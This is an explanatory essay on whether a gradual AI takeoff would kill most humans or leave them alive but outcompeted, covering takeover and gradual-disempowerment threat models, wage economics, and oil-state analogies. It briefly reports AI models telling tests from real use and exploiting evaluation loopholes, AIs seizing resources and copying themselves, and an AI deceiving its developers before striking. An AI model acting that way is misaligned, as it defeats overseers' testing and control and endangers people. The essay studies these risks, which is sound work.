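# Would a smooth AI takeoff with imperfect safeguards eliminate most humans within decades, or leave them outcompeted but alive?

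## What is the claim, and what does it assume?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence, transforming the economy on the way. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every task. *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, defines a hard takeoff as one that lasts minutes, days or months, and a soft takeoff as one that lasts years or decades. Most people who write on the subject fear a hard takeoff more. A soft takeoff seems likelier to end well overall, according to *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, though it is not clearly safer in every respect.

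In October 2025, Raymond Arnold argued in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* that most people would probably die even if takeoff were gradual and the machines fairly friendly, as optimists assume.

In a smooth takeoff, AI becomes more capable over years, without a sudden jump that gives a single system or group control. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims match what its developers, or people in general, want. A partly aligned AI might be considerate towards people but unwilling to give up much for them. Safeguards are all the means of keeping AI from harming or displacing people, including training, monitoring, defences, laws and treaties. Imperfect safeguards work most of the time, but nobody knows whether they would hold indefinitely or against much more capable AI.

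A multipolar world has many powerful actors, human or AI, and none can set rules for all. Arnold and Dakara, in *Multipolar Scenarios*, define it as a world that no single AI or agent takes over. The opposite is a singleton, Bostrom's term in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to fend off any threat to its supremacy.

### The thesis and its hedges

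Arnold guesses that most biological humans will die some 10 to 80 years after a smooth, fairly friendly takeoff, unless people fully solve alignment early and end up with extremely robust safeguards. He uses "dying" broadly. It includes humanity dying out, which could happen without any killing, and uploading, the copying of a human mind onto a computer, when the person's consent is doubtful. It also includes people having to leave their humanity behind much faster than they would like. The mildest fate on his list is escape to habitats in deep space, which something else later consumes. All of these outcomes would dismay an ordinary person of the 20th century.

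The claim is broader than its title, so a reader who regards an upload as a survivor could accept everything Arnold predicts and still count far fewer deaths. Its meaning also depends on the timescale. Over 80 years, nearly every adult now living would die of old age anyway, so the claim must be about births that don't happen or children who don't grow up as ordinary humans. Over 10 years, it means that billions of people die early or leave their bodies. In a footnote, Arnold calls 80 years very unrealistic, presumably because he thinks it is too long. He expects events near the limits of intelligence to run hundreds or thousands of times faster than people are used to.

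He says he isn't strongly asserting that everyone obviously dies, and asks readers to treat his conclusion as a moderately confident guess unless they learn something new. He says he is very uncertain about his own model, but has seen no convincing counterargument and invites some. He attaches no percentage to the conclusion. He treats it as a default, which shifts the burden of proof onto people who expect things to turn out well. Whether they should accept that burden depends on the premises.

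### Seven conditions

Arnold's first assumption is political: nobody can bring about a global halt to AI development or a takeoff under global control. This rules out the most direct way to avoid the danger, and it is the only one of his early assumptions that an optimist might find too pessimistic.

He then supposes that superintelligence is moderately likely to be somewhat nice. He explained in the comments that he was conceding that well-meaning developers build a human-level system that is, for most practical purposes, more moral than the average person. Such a system might even alter itself so that it no longer felt tempted to take things from weaker beings. The argument therefore does not depend on hostile machines, at least not at the start.

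Arnold also assumes that people can run many experiments on near-human AI and learn a fair amount from them about systems somewhat above human level. This is optimistic. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by a large international group of experts, found that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release. Even if Arnold's assumption holds, the experiments would teach people only about the next step up, not about far more capable AI.

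The scenario also assumes that people strengthen their control over superhuman AIs and use them to build a kind of immune system, which detects and neutralises any system that tries to improve itself explosively (forum writers call this a "FOOM"). In this scenario, these defences prevent a sudden takeover and keep the world multipolar by stopping any one system from winning.

Arnold stipulates the last two conditions rather than deriving them from the others. One is that nobody fully solves alignment, so nobody can safely build and use AI at the limit of its possible ability. The other is that nobody makes up for this before groups of powerful but only partly aligned AIs dominate the solar system. Anyone who thinks that AI assistants would solve alignment a few years into such a takeoff can reject his scenario without finding a flaw in its reasoning.

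Arnold uses Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* to illustrate the resulting world. In the novel, a planetary defence network that grew out of the World Health Organization contains repeated outbreaks of self-copying machines, and Earth is a protected zone. Something like property rights survives, but AIs and uploads trade through a system called Economics 2.0, which ordinary humans are too slow to take part in. Arnold expects that even in such a world, normal humans and most of what they care about would die out within a few decades.

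In the same footnote, Arnold calls all of the favourable assumptions very unrealistic, and explains that he chose the most optimistic version he found coherent because many people seem to expect something like it. The implied reasoning is that if things end badly under these assumptions, they would end worse under less favourable ones. That follows only if each assumption improves people's chances, and one of them may not. Defences that prevent any single winner also guarantee many competitors, and Arnold expects AI lineages that prioritise gaining resources and copying themselves to spread at the expense of the rest. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, says, however, that multipolar scenarios tend to be safer for humanity than those with one dominant AI.

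### Whom the argument is aimed at

Arnold is arguing against people who expect life to go on much as it does now, still decentralised but faster. They expect some mess, but think people will cope and the result will be acceptable. He suspects that they picture only the early stage of a takeoff, when humans can still follow what is happening.

One member of that camp replied with an analogy to 1712. Someone who saw the first industrial steam engines then might have foreseen mills, ships and trains, but never nuclear weapons or the internet, and any detailed plan for a permanently good future would have failed or done damage. The commenter argued that central control over the future looked no better than muddling through, but did not claim that muddling through was likely to work. Arnold agreed with much of this. He said he had written in an earlier heading that there was no safe way of muddling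 through at all, then changed it because people might plausibly muddle their way into lasting safeguards. The two still disagree about whether people can say anything useful in advance about where they need to end up, which Arnold thinks is possible.

Arnold also does not argue against people who hope to use AI to solve alignment completely and then let safe superintelligence change the situation. He has doubts about that plan but does not argue them here. A second commenter described a related view, that nobody ever finds a solution that justifies confidence but the AIs turn out to be aligned anyway. Arnold replied that he was not arguing against this either. This exemption is large, because many people who are relaxed about AI may hold some version of that view without having stated it. For them, the dispute is about how well present training methods will work, which Arnold's post does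 not try to settle.

In a third variant, which does not fit his conditions neatly, the AIs obey rival people, so they are aligned with their owners and not with humanity at large. Another commenter pointed out that powerful humans with obedient superhuman AIs would not need everybody else, although keeping everybody else alive would also take very little of their resources.

### Smooth takeoff and sudden takeover

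The older picture of AI catastrophe instead begins with what the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, describes how this happens. Developers or the AI itself can redesign digital systems quickly, and each improvement makes the next one easier. One system, or a group of systems acting together, pulls far ahead and takes control. The result is an AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human aims hold effectively all power.

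Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this kind of risk decisive and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms build up until they cross a threshold. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, developed a version of accumulative risk. Disempowerment is the loss of the ability to steer what happens to oneself and to society. In their account, it happens as AI replaces people in many small steps, and no AI has to plot anything. They use "alignment" for institutions as well as machines. An economy is aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want, and economies have done so largely because they depended on people's work. Arnold's scenario begins in much the same way but goes on to superintelligence and a scramble for resources beyond Earth. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* requires neither.

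A smooth takeoff could be faster than a sudden one, because each generation of AI helps to build the next, rather than AI contributing to AI research only near the end. Arnold objected to the term "slow takeoff" for this reason in an earlier post, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* gives the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over a full four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. That means growth of about 19 percent a year, and then 100 percent. One reader of Arnold's earlier post recalled Christiano's comparison with an industrial revolution running a hundred times faster, which would take a year and a half instead of 150 years. Another thought that Christiano had 5 to 10 years in mind.

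Another reader proposed asking whether the takeoff happens inside one project or across many, rather than how fast it happens. For the fate of ordinary people, this is probably the better question. If power is spread out, findings about a lone AI that seizes control apply only where the reasoning doesn't depend on there being one winner. An estimate of the resources AIs would need to feed humanity still applies well enough, but a story about how one AI deceives its developers and then strikes does not.

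Smoothness is also an assumption rather than a forecast. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that society would accept a gradual takeoff quietly. He criticizes Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for describing only feedback loops that make matters worse, and leaving out strikes, bans, countermovements and open conflict. Arnold's post has the same gap, since it rules out a global halt and then says little about resistance. Jedlička describes his historical parallels as heuristic. They give reason to expect a less smooth path, with branches and reversals, but not to expect that resistance would succeed.

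### A ladder of outcomes

People who disagree about AI and human survival are often talking about different outcomes. Five of them form a rough ladder:

1. People lose their jobs, and most can no longer live by working.
2. They lose political influence, so that governments and companies can ignore them at no cost.
3. They lose control for good, with no realistic way of getting it back.
4. Most people die.
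5. All people die, which is extinction.

Each step can happen without the next. In a hypothetical country, machines do all the paid work, while citizens live on a state dividend and can still vote governments out of office. Later, elections become a formality, but a human assembly keeps the power to shut the machines down and start again. Later still, nobody has that power, but citizens still receive their dividend and live to ninety. Then the machines take most of the farmland for power plants, and nine in ten people starve while the rest survive on a reserve. The final step would happen only if the reserve were lost too.

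Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, draw the upper distinctions similarly. They define permanent disempowerment as compatible with biological survival and even prosperity, while extinction requires that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. They also separate a population that can no longer reproduce from one that is already gone, which helps in interpreting Arnold's phrase "dying out". Between the third and fourth steps, Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but command a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs although the economy around them is rich. How far apart the third and fourth steps lie depends partly on the resources needed to preserve Earth, which Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates would likely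 be less than a billionth of what AIs would eventually have.

The steps can happen in a different order. A pandemic could kill most people and leave the survivors in charge, and a sudden takeover could kill people who still had jobs. Arnold's thesis belongs on the fourth step, along with forced uploading and loss of humanity.

Being "outcompeted" means being unable to earn, hold or defend resources against more capable rivals, whether or not one survives. The word does not refer to any single step of the argument. One of Arnold's commenters argued that if the holders of a region of space could make it impossible to conquer, outcompeted people would lose only the matter and energy beyond their borders and would not go extinct. The commenter doubted that such a defence is possible, but the example shows that Arnold needs more than the premise that AIs would be better at everything.

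### What has to be true

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a short route from the first step to the fourth: AI spreads through the economy, displaces people from viable jobs and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. That route skips many points where something could intervene, and Sienicki and Sienicki rightly ask for a separate argument at each transition. For Arnold's conclusion to follow, AI must first take away people's earnings, and property or public payments must fail to replace them. Governments and companies must then stop serving people whose work, taxes and consent they no longer need. Machine industry must grow large enough, within decades, to compete for the land, energy and clean air that keep people alive. The AIs in charge of it must care too little about people to leave them a share, or, if the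 first generations do care, competition must erode that concern in their successors. The safeguards must also fail at some point along the way and stay broken long enough to matter. The number of deaths and their timing become the issue only if all of this happens. If the chain breaks partway, people remain alive but outcompeted, and the remaining questions are how they would live and whether survival without control would itself be a catastrophe.

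## Could people still earn or own a living?

Most people live on their own wages or those of someone in their household. Economists often respond to the worry that AI will take all the jobs with the principle of comparative advantage, which goes back to David Ricardo in the early 19th century. According to this principle, two producers gain from trade if each concentrates on whatever it gives up least to make, even if one is better at everything.

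Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. The AI gives up 10 reports for each meal it cooks, but the person gives up only half a report. If the person cooks two meals and sells them to the AI's owner for four reports each, he ends the hour with eight reports instead of the one he could have written. The owner gives up four reports per meal instead of 10, so both gain from the trade and the person has a job.

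The job pays well because there is only one AI and its time is scarce. If the owner can copy the AI, anyone who wants more meals can rent another one, so nobody will pay a person more for a meal than it would cost to have an AI cook it. The person cooks a fifth as fast, so his hour is worth at most a fifth of an AI's. He still has a comparative advantage in cooking, but the most he can earn falls with the price of an AI hour. If an AI hour costs 10 dollars, he can earn at most 2 dollars an hour. If it costs 50 cents, he can earn at most 10 cents an hour, or a dollar for a ten-hour day.

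Cheap AI labour also lowers many prices, which partly offsets the fall in wages. AI cooks now charge 5 cents a meal, so an hour's pay still buys the cooking of two meals, as many as the person could cook himself in that time. But growing the ingredients takes land and energy, which the owners of AIs also want for data centres, factories and power plants. If their bids push the price of ingredients for a day's meals from 50 cents to 3 dollars, a day's wage buys only a third of a day's food. Comparative advantage guarantees people some work, but it doesn't guarantee a wage they can live on once they have to compete with the owners of AIs for things in fixed supply.

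### Wages below the cost of food

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could push wages below what people need to survive. AGI here means technology that can replace people in every kind of work, including physical work. In a competitive market, a worker earns roughly what one more worker adds to output. When the number of workers grows and the amount of land doesn't, each extra worker adds less.

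Barnett uses a standard formula in which output depends on technology, labour, machines and land. Under this formula, if land earns 10 percent of all income, and labour and machines both multiply a thousandfold, wages fall by about half unless better technology doubles productivity in the meantime. If land earns 5 percent, wages fall by about 30 percent.

Those effects are mild for so much growth, and Barnett thinks technology could outweigh them for many years after AGI arrives. He is pessimistic about the long run because inventors must eventually run out of large improvements to find. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year would multiply output by about 10<sup>129</sup> over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

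In a purely human economy, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die, labour becomes scarce and wages recover. AI removes this lower limit. The lowest possible wage then depends on how much energy an AI needs to do the job, which could be much less than a person needs.

Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence by 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. His argument about the limits of technology does little to explain the 2045 estimate, because he believes those limits are still far off. For the next 20 years, the danger is that AI workers multiply faster than the factories, roads and railways that make their work productive. A shortage of infrastructure is easier to overcome than a shortage of land, because AIs can help build more of it.

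### The price of copying a worker

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from similar assumptions and reaches a gentler conclusion. He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from supplementary work, which people value but growth doesn't require. Producing energy and food probably belongs to the first group, and hospitality and the arts to the second. As computing power ("compute") expands, AI takes over all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it. A person's wage then settles at the value of the compute needed to replicate their work, like the cook's wage above. Supplementary work that only people do pays less than that, since otherwise someone would automate it.

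Restrepo argues that AI would have to enter every kind of essential work for the economy to keep growing, although Ricardo's principle seems to imply that AIs would specialise and leave some of it to people. The number of people is fixed, so any essential work left to them alone would hold back everything else. Even in Ricardo's own example with two countries and two goods, a sufficiently large country produces both, and its costs set their relative prices.

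Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages end up higher than before AGI, if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI, they could produce what they used to. In an efficient economy, no such move can increase total output, so the workers must already contribute, and earn, at least as much as they would in the zone.

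The proof fails if production needs other finite resources, as Restrepo acknowledges, because the people in the zone would have to bid against the AI economy for them. He adds that wages and land rents together would still rise, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But people own unequal amounts of land, so a tenant farmer could lose his living while total wages and rents rose. Even the more favourable result concerns total wages rather than each worker's pay.

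*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a reply to Restrepo, assumes that compute is limited, whereas Restrepo assumes it grows without limit. If replicating people's part in some essential physical task would take more compute than will ever exist, people would keep doing that task, which would preserve some jobs. That condition is hard to meet. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and that the economy's computing capacity could eventually reach 10<sup>54</sup>. By those figures, a trillionth of a trillionth of that capacity would exceed all human brains combined.

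### A race between automation and machine building

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study the path to full automation. They rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to perform them, and assume that machines become able to do increasingly difficult tasks. Automation makes the economy more productive, but it also pushes workers into a shrinking set of tasks that only people can do, which lowers wages in the later stages. Saving and investment counteract this by adding machines, which makes workers relatively scarcer. Whether wages rise or fall depends on whether automation or the growth in the stock of machines is faster.

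In one simulation of a 20-year transition, wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines can do every task. In a five-year transition, wages collapse after about three years. The economy ends up growing by 18 percent a year, but wages stay flat.

"Collapse" here means that wages fall to the point where a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital, which happens once workers and machines are interchangeable at the margin. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, wages fall from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, or by nearly two-thirds. A cut of that size would be severe in a rich country, but average pay there would remain far above the present cost of food. A person already living close to subsistence could not survive such a cut without other income.

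In another simulation, a burst of automation is followed by a long series of tasks that are hard to automate. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, when there is enough new machinery to make labour scarce again. Households without savings would struggle to support themselves until then.

Adding a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, to the model makes the outlook for wages worse. Korinek and Suh give this resource 10 percent of income and assume a gradual business-as-usual path, on which wages would otherwise rise forever. With the resource included, wages peak after about 10 years and labour is no longer scarce after 25, because the fixed resource eventually stops the building of new machines while automation continues. Society could keep wages up by reserving jobs such as judge or priest for people, or by slowing automation, but it would give up a growing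 share of its output.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that people in these debates often leave key assumptions unstated. For wages, the most important assumption is about natural resources. Restrepo's optimistic result leaves them out, while Barnett's long-run argument depends on them. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, estimates that natural resources now earn only about 5 percent of world income, with few signs of a rise. Trammell and Patel expect that share to approach 100 percent eventually if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Wages could therefore do well for a long time and still end below subsistence.

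### Labour's share of income

There is more agreement about the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. Restrepo expects it to fall to roughly zero under full automation, as do Trammell and Patel, who argue that the accumulation of wealth used to correct itself. Extra hammers are of little use without workers to swing them, so as owners acquired more, the return on each hammer fell and wages rose. Robots that can use the hammers and build more robots would end this correction.

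Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that labour's share of income would fall to zero only under narrow conditions. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people across the whole economy, or the return on capital must stay high enough to attract more saving forever, however much capital already exists. He thinks capital's share could plausibly rise to 60 or 70 percent and then stop. Land shortages could stop the rise, and so could rapid progress, because investors demand a higher return on a chip that next year's model will make obsolete.

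Albrecht may well be right about labour's share of income, but this protects workers less than it seems to. In Korinek and Suh's version with a fixed resource, capital stops accumulating and labour keeps a positive share permanently, but wages are low because nobody builds the additional machines that would have made labour scarce again.

Human services might also keep the share up. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, described an experiment with art prints when Patel interviewed him and Trammell in June 2026. Buyers offered much more for a unique print by a person than for one by an AI. When they heard there were 500 copies, their offers for the human print dropped sharply, but their offers for the AI print didn't change. Imas thinks people pay for a connection with the maker, so a human worker, unlike a horse, can be part of what the customer is buying. For this reason, a doctor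 might keep a job delivering diagnoses in person even if AI did all the other work.

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell accepts that if machine-made goods become so plentiful that people tire of them, even a mild taste for live concerts could direct most spending towards musicians. He thinks this probably won't happen, because AI will keep inventing new things to buy. Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth now because competitors kept introducing other drinks, even though its maker could produce as much as it liked. Consumers also have limited time, so going to a human performance means giving up entertainment that may be far better in every other respect. The soda analogy is suggestive, but nobody knows whether people value human company in the same way as a brand.

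Wages could still rise or fall. If labour's share fell from 60 percent to 1 percent while output grew 128-fold, total wages would slightly more than double. According to *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), labour's share falls if AI can replace labour fairly easily, but the wage itself falls only if replacement is easier still. According to *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income near full automation depends on how fast the remaining human tasks disappear compared with how much AI raises people's productivity in those tasks and improves the economy around them.

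The historical record is consistent with wages rising while labour's share of income shrinks, although economists dispute whether the share has shrunk. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) gives official figures in which the American labour share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, and estimates that further automation would still raise average wages. Imas points out that accounting rules have changed, and cites work that finds no decline under constant rules.

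### Living on capital

If people can't earn a living, they could live on what they own. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect automation to make most people much better off even if wages fall below subsistence, because wages are only one source of income. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this conclusion. The models also imply that anyone who owns enough capital would be much better off, even if wages fall that low.

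Many people now own no capital. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel, and in 2022, 42 percent held no stocks. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently well over 0.9 for publicly traded stocks. The highest national income figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. If all income came from capital, American incomes would be at least about as unequal as American wealth is now.

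The kind of property matters too. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, mostly their homes. A cheap house gives its owner somewhere to live, but contributes nothing to making robots or chips. It also comes with little land, whereas the price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

A small stake could still be enough, though people who start with no capital would have no investment income. An income of 3 dollars a day comes to 1,095 dollars a year, which takes about 22,000 dollars of capital at a 5 percent return. Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher in a fully automated economy, and at 50 percent, about 2,200 dollars would be enough. But small investors often can't get those returns. Private firms, which are mostly closed to them, held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent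 now.

Poor countries face the same problem on a larger scale. For the past 75 years, the poorest have on average grown faster than the richest by importing machines for their underused workers to operate. If workers no longer add much to production, Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or end. Countries' relative incomes per person would then roughly reflect how much capital each had at the start.

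### The cost of keeping everyone alive

People with neither wages nor capital would need public payments or charity. The World Bank's extreme poverty line is 3 dollars a day, adjusted for price differences between countries. Paying that to all 8.2 billion people would cost about 9 trillion dollars a year, or about 4.5 percent of world output, which is roughly 200 trillion dollars with the same adjustment. The poverty line is in 2021 prices and the output figure is in more recent ones. With both in the same prices, the share would be closer to 5 percent.

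After seven doublings, output would be 128 times larger, and the same payments would take 0.035 percent of it. At the 18 percent annual growth in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, seven doublings take about 29 years. In a 2026 study led from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Ezra Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI specialists, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected American growth of 2.5 percent a year, and at that rate seven doublings take almost two centuries.

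The calculation assumes that necessities stay at today's prices. Suppose instead that a fifth of the 3 dollars pays for the use of land and the rest for goods that machines can make in any quantity. In Barnett's formula, land receives a constant share of income, so if output grows 128-fold on the same area, so does the rent on each acre. Subsistence then costs about 79 dollars a day per person. Providing it for everyone would take 0.9 percent of world output, which is much more than 0.035 percent but still a small share. A person whose wage had doubled from 10 to 20 dollars a day could not cover that cost.

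If natural resources also became scarcer relative to everything else, and their share of income rose from 5 to 50 percent, subsistence would cost about 770 dollars a day, or 9 percent of output. Expensive energy would have a similar effect. These figures could be too high, because Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, and new ways of producing food might need less of them. Still, a basic income that looked generous in the first year could become worthless within a few decades unless it rose with the price of food and housing.

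One way to make the payment rise automatically would be to fund it from resource rents. Natural resources now earn about 5 percent of the world's income, slightly more than it would cost to give everyone 3 dollars a day. After seven doublings, subsistence would take less than a fifth of those rents in either of the cases above, because the rents rise along with the price of land. Trammell and Patel note that owners can't move land abroad to avoid a tax, and that taxing land doesn't reduce its supply. They argue that resource taxes wouldn't be enough to remedy inequality, because such taxes can't raise more than the resources earn, but keeping everyone alive would take much less revenue than keeping incomes similar.

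To limit inequality itself, they propose a high and progressive tax on capital. Countries would have to coordinate it, because otherwise investors could put their new money in lower-tax countries. When capital returns 5 percent a year and investors reinvest everything, a low-tax country takes about a decade to have twice as much capital as a high-tax country that started with the same amount. At a return of 100 percent, it takes a year at most.

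Albrecht objects that such a tax would hurt workers for as long as the economy still needs them, since it would leave each worker with fewer machines. Korinek and Suh's model supports this objection, because anything that discourages investment lowers wages while they depend on investment keeping ahead of automation. The case for the tax gets stronger as wages matter less, but if governments wait until wages have collapsed, the capital may already have gone.

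The world's ability to support the poor has never ensured that they receive enough to live on. Hundreds of millions of people now live on less than 3 dollars a day, although the world could easily afford to raise them above that line. Transfers and property would both depend on governments continuing to honour them.

### The jobs figures so far

The labour market has not collapsed. In June 2026, Imas told Patel that employment among people of prime working age was at its second-highest peak on record, after the one in 2000. The groups that Karger and colleagues surveyed expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but only small declines in the share of people in the labour force, in line with the ageing of the population.

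In a more extreme scenario from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by the AI company Anthropic, American output is 32 percent higher by 2030. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while other wages grow faster than they otherwise would. A large AI boom could therefore hurt office workers without lowering everyone's wages.

These figures are very weak evidence about a world with superintelligence. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, wages rise before they collapse, so a healthy labour market in the early years is consistent with both good and bad outcomes. Job counts also leave out pay. When automatic switching replaced American telephone operators over about 20 years from 1920, most found other jobs, but at lower pay. Imas complains that economists lack the data they need to predict demand for human work, such as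 how much more customers would pay to keep a person involved.

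## Would governments and companies still serve people they no longer needed?

Governments have long had selfish reasons to look after their people. They need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a government that ruins its population tends to be poor and badly defended. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when that need disappears. People steer economies, cultures and states partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters even more that these systems can't run without human work and human minds. This dependence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen such a system run without people.

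Companies pay wages, and workers spend them on what they want. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American output, so most production follows human wants. If wages disappear and nothing replaces them, companies will produce for whoever has the money instead.

Ideologies also depend on people to spread them, so a movement that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. This has limited the harm an ideology can do. If AIs wrote, recommended and repeated most of what circulates, a destructive movement could outlast its human followers. A small early example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 developed a moody, sometimes hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users shared its conversations online, and these entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems.

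Dependence on people is easiest to see in states. Citizens pay the taxes, officials apply the laws and can bend them, and even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers who are willing to fire on a crowd. They may have relatives in it, and they can refuse the order or stand aside while others overthrow the government.

AI could replace workers, officials and the guards who protect rulers, and each replacement would make sense to whoever ordered it. A company whose managers insist on approving every decision loses business to a faster rival. A government that relies on human analysts worries about countries that use AI instead. Employers must also pay human workers minimum wages, make social security contributions and follow safety rules, while few such requirements apply to AI systems. Once students expect machines to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, which speeds up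 the change.

Normally one institution can restrain another, as when a state regulates companies. But companies can also influence the state and the culture. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to sway governments and public attitudes. Companies that no longer served people could likewise use their wealth to make the state and the culture serve people less.

### A state that lives on AI profits

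A hypothetical democracy gets half its revenue from taxes on wages and a tenth from taxes on companies. Over 15 years, AI takes over most paid work. Most wage tax revenue disappears, so parliament raises taxes on the AI companies and pays every citizen a dividend. At first most people are better off, with a decent income and no need to work.

But spending a billion on schools no longer brings in more tax from higher earnings, while spending it on power plants lets the AI companies expand and pay more tax. The companies can also threaten to move abroad, which would cost the government most of its income. Citizens have no jobs, so they can't put pressure on the government by striking. When money is short, the government freezes the dividend rather than raise the companies' taxes, even though rents keep rising. People plan protests, but the police use AI to identify the organisers and arrest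 them beforehand. Voters then throw the government out, but its successor has the same budget constraints and still depends on the same companies for most of its income.

When citizens turn to the state for protection from the economy, they come to depend on it just as it has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit's group call this shifting the burden.

The argument is weakest on elections. As long as votes decide who governs, ministers have a strong reason to keep spending on voters, however little those voters produce. Rich democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. But workers have reasons to support that spending, because their parents are pensioners or will be, and they expect to grow old themselves. No democracy has yet had to look after a majority whose only bargaining power was its votes. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to survive in form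 while politicians rely on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and explain existing ones. That could happen, but it is a guess about how politicians would behave and doesn't follow from the tax figures alone.

### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, look for evidence in rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing their citizens. Many of these states grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. One reason is that rulers gain little by educating people they don't need to tax. Drago and Laine expect AI to create an "intelligence curse" that works the same way but is stronger, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to manage it.

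In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would see it as a sign of the curse if rich countries began to get similar shares of their revenue from AI companies.

Some of their examples prove little. The Democratic Republic of Congo has over $24 trillion worth of minerals in the ground, and nearly three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. But the World Bank, which they quote, blames a long history of war, upheaval and authoritarian rule. These could keep a country poor wherever its government got its money, though the minerals may have given people something to fight over.

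Drago and Laine also quote a more informative comparison, by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over 8,000 dollars a head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades afterwards. In Oman, public services grew quickly, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, and the death rate fell only from 263 to 109.

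Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of being overthrown. Rulers want to stay in power and keep as much of the money as they can, so they build a welfare state when revolt is a credible threat. This explanation fits most of the Gulf monarchies as well as Oman. It is bad news for people living under autocrats whose advanced AI can spot every conspiracy and whose drones can put it down, because those autocrats have less to fear. Drago and Laine add that a ruler who has bought off his people can always go back to repression.

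Norway escaped the curse in another way. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per citizen, and the country ranks second on the United Nations' Human Development Index. According to the economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to its finance ministry, Norway was already a stable democracy with little corruption, working courts and a watchful press when it found oil. Similarly, Masi and Ricciuti found in a 2019 study that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

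This is encouraging for people in rich democracies, but much less so for everyone else. Even Norway is an incomplete test, because the state still gets most of its revenue from other sources and needs its people to run the hospitals, the army and the oil platforms. Nobody knows whether good institutions would hold up if people were no longer needed at all.

Governments might also find AI income harder to collect than oil income. Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes oil as the easiest industry to tax, and one where high initial investment tends to put the state in charge. An oil field can't leave the country, but an AI company can move its profits and build its next data centre elsewhere. The owners of AI companies could therefore end up with more power than any oil minister has had. Another difference from oil is that slow growth, a large part of the resource curse, is unlikely in an economy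 full of AI workers.

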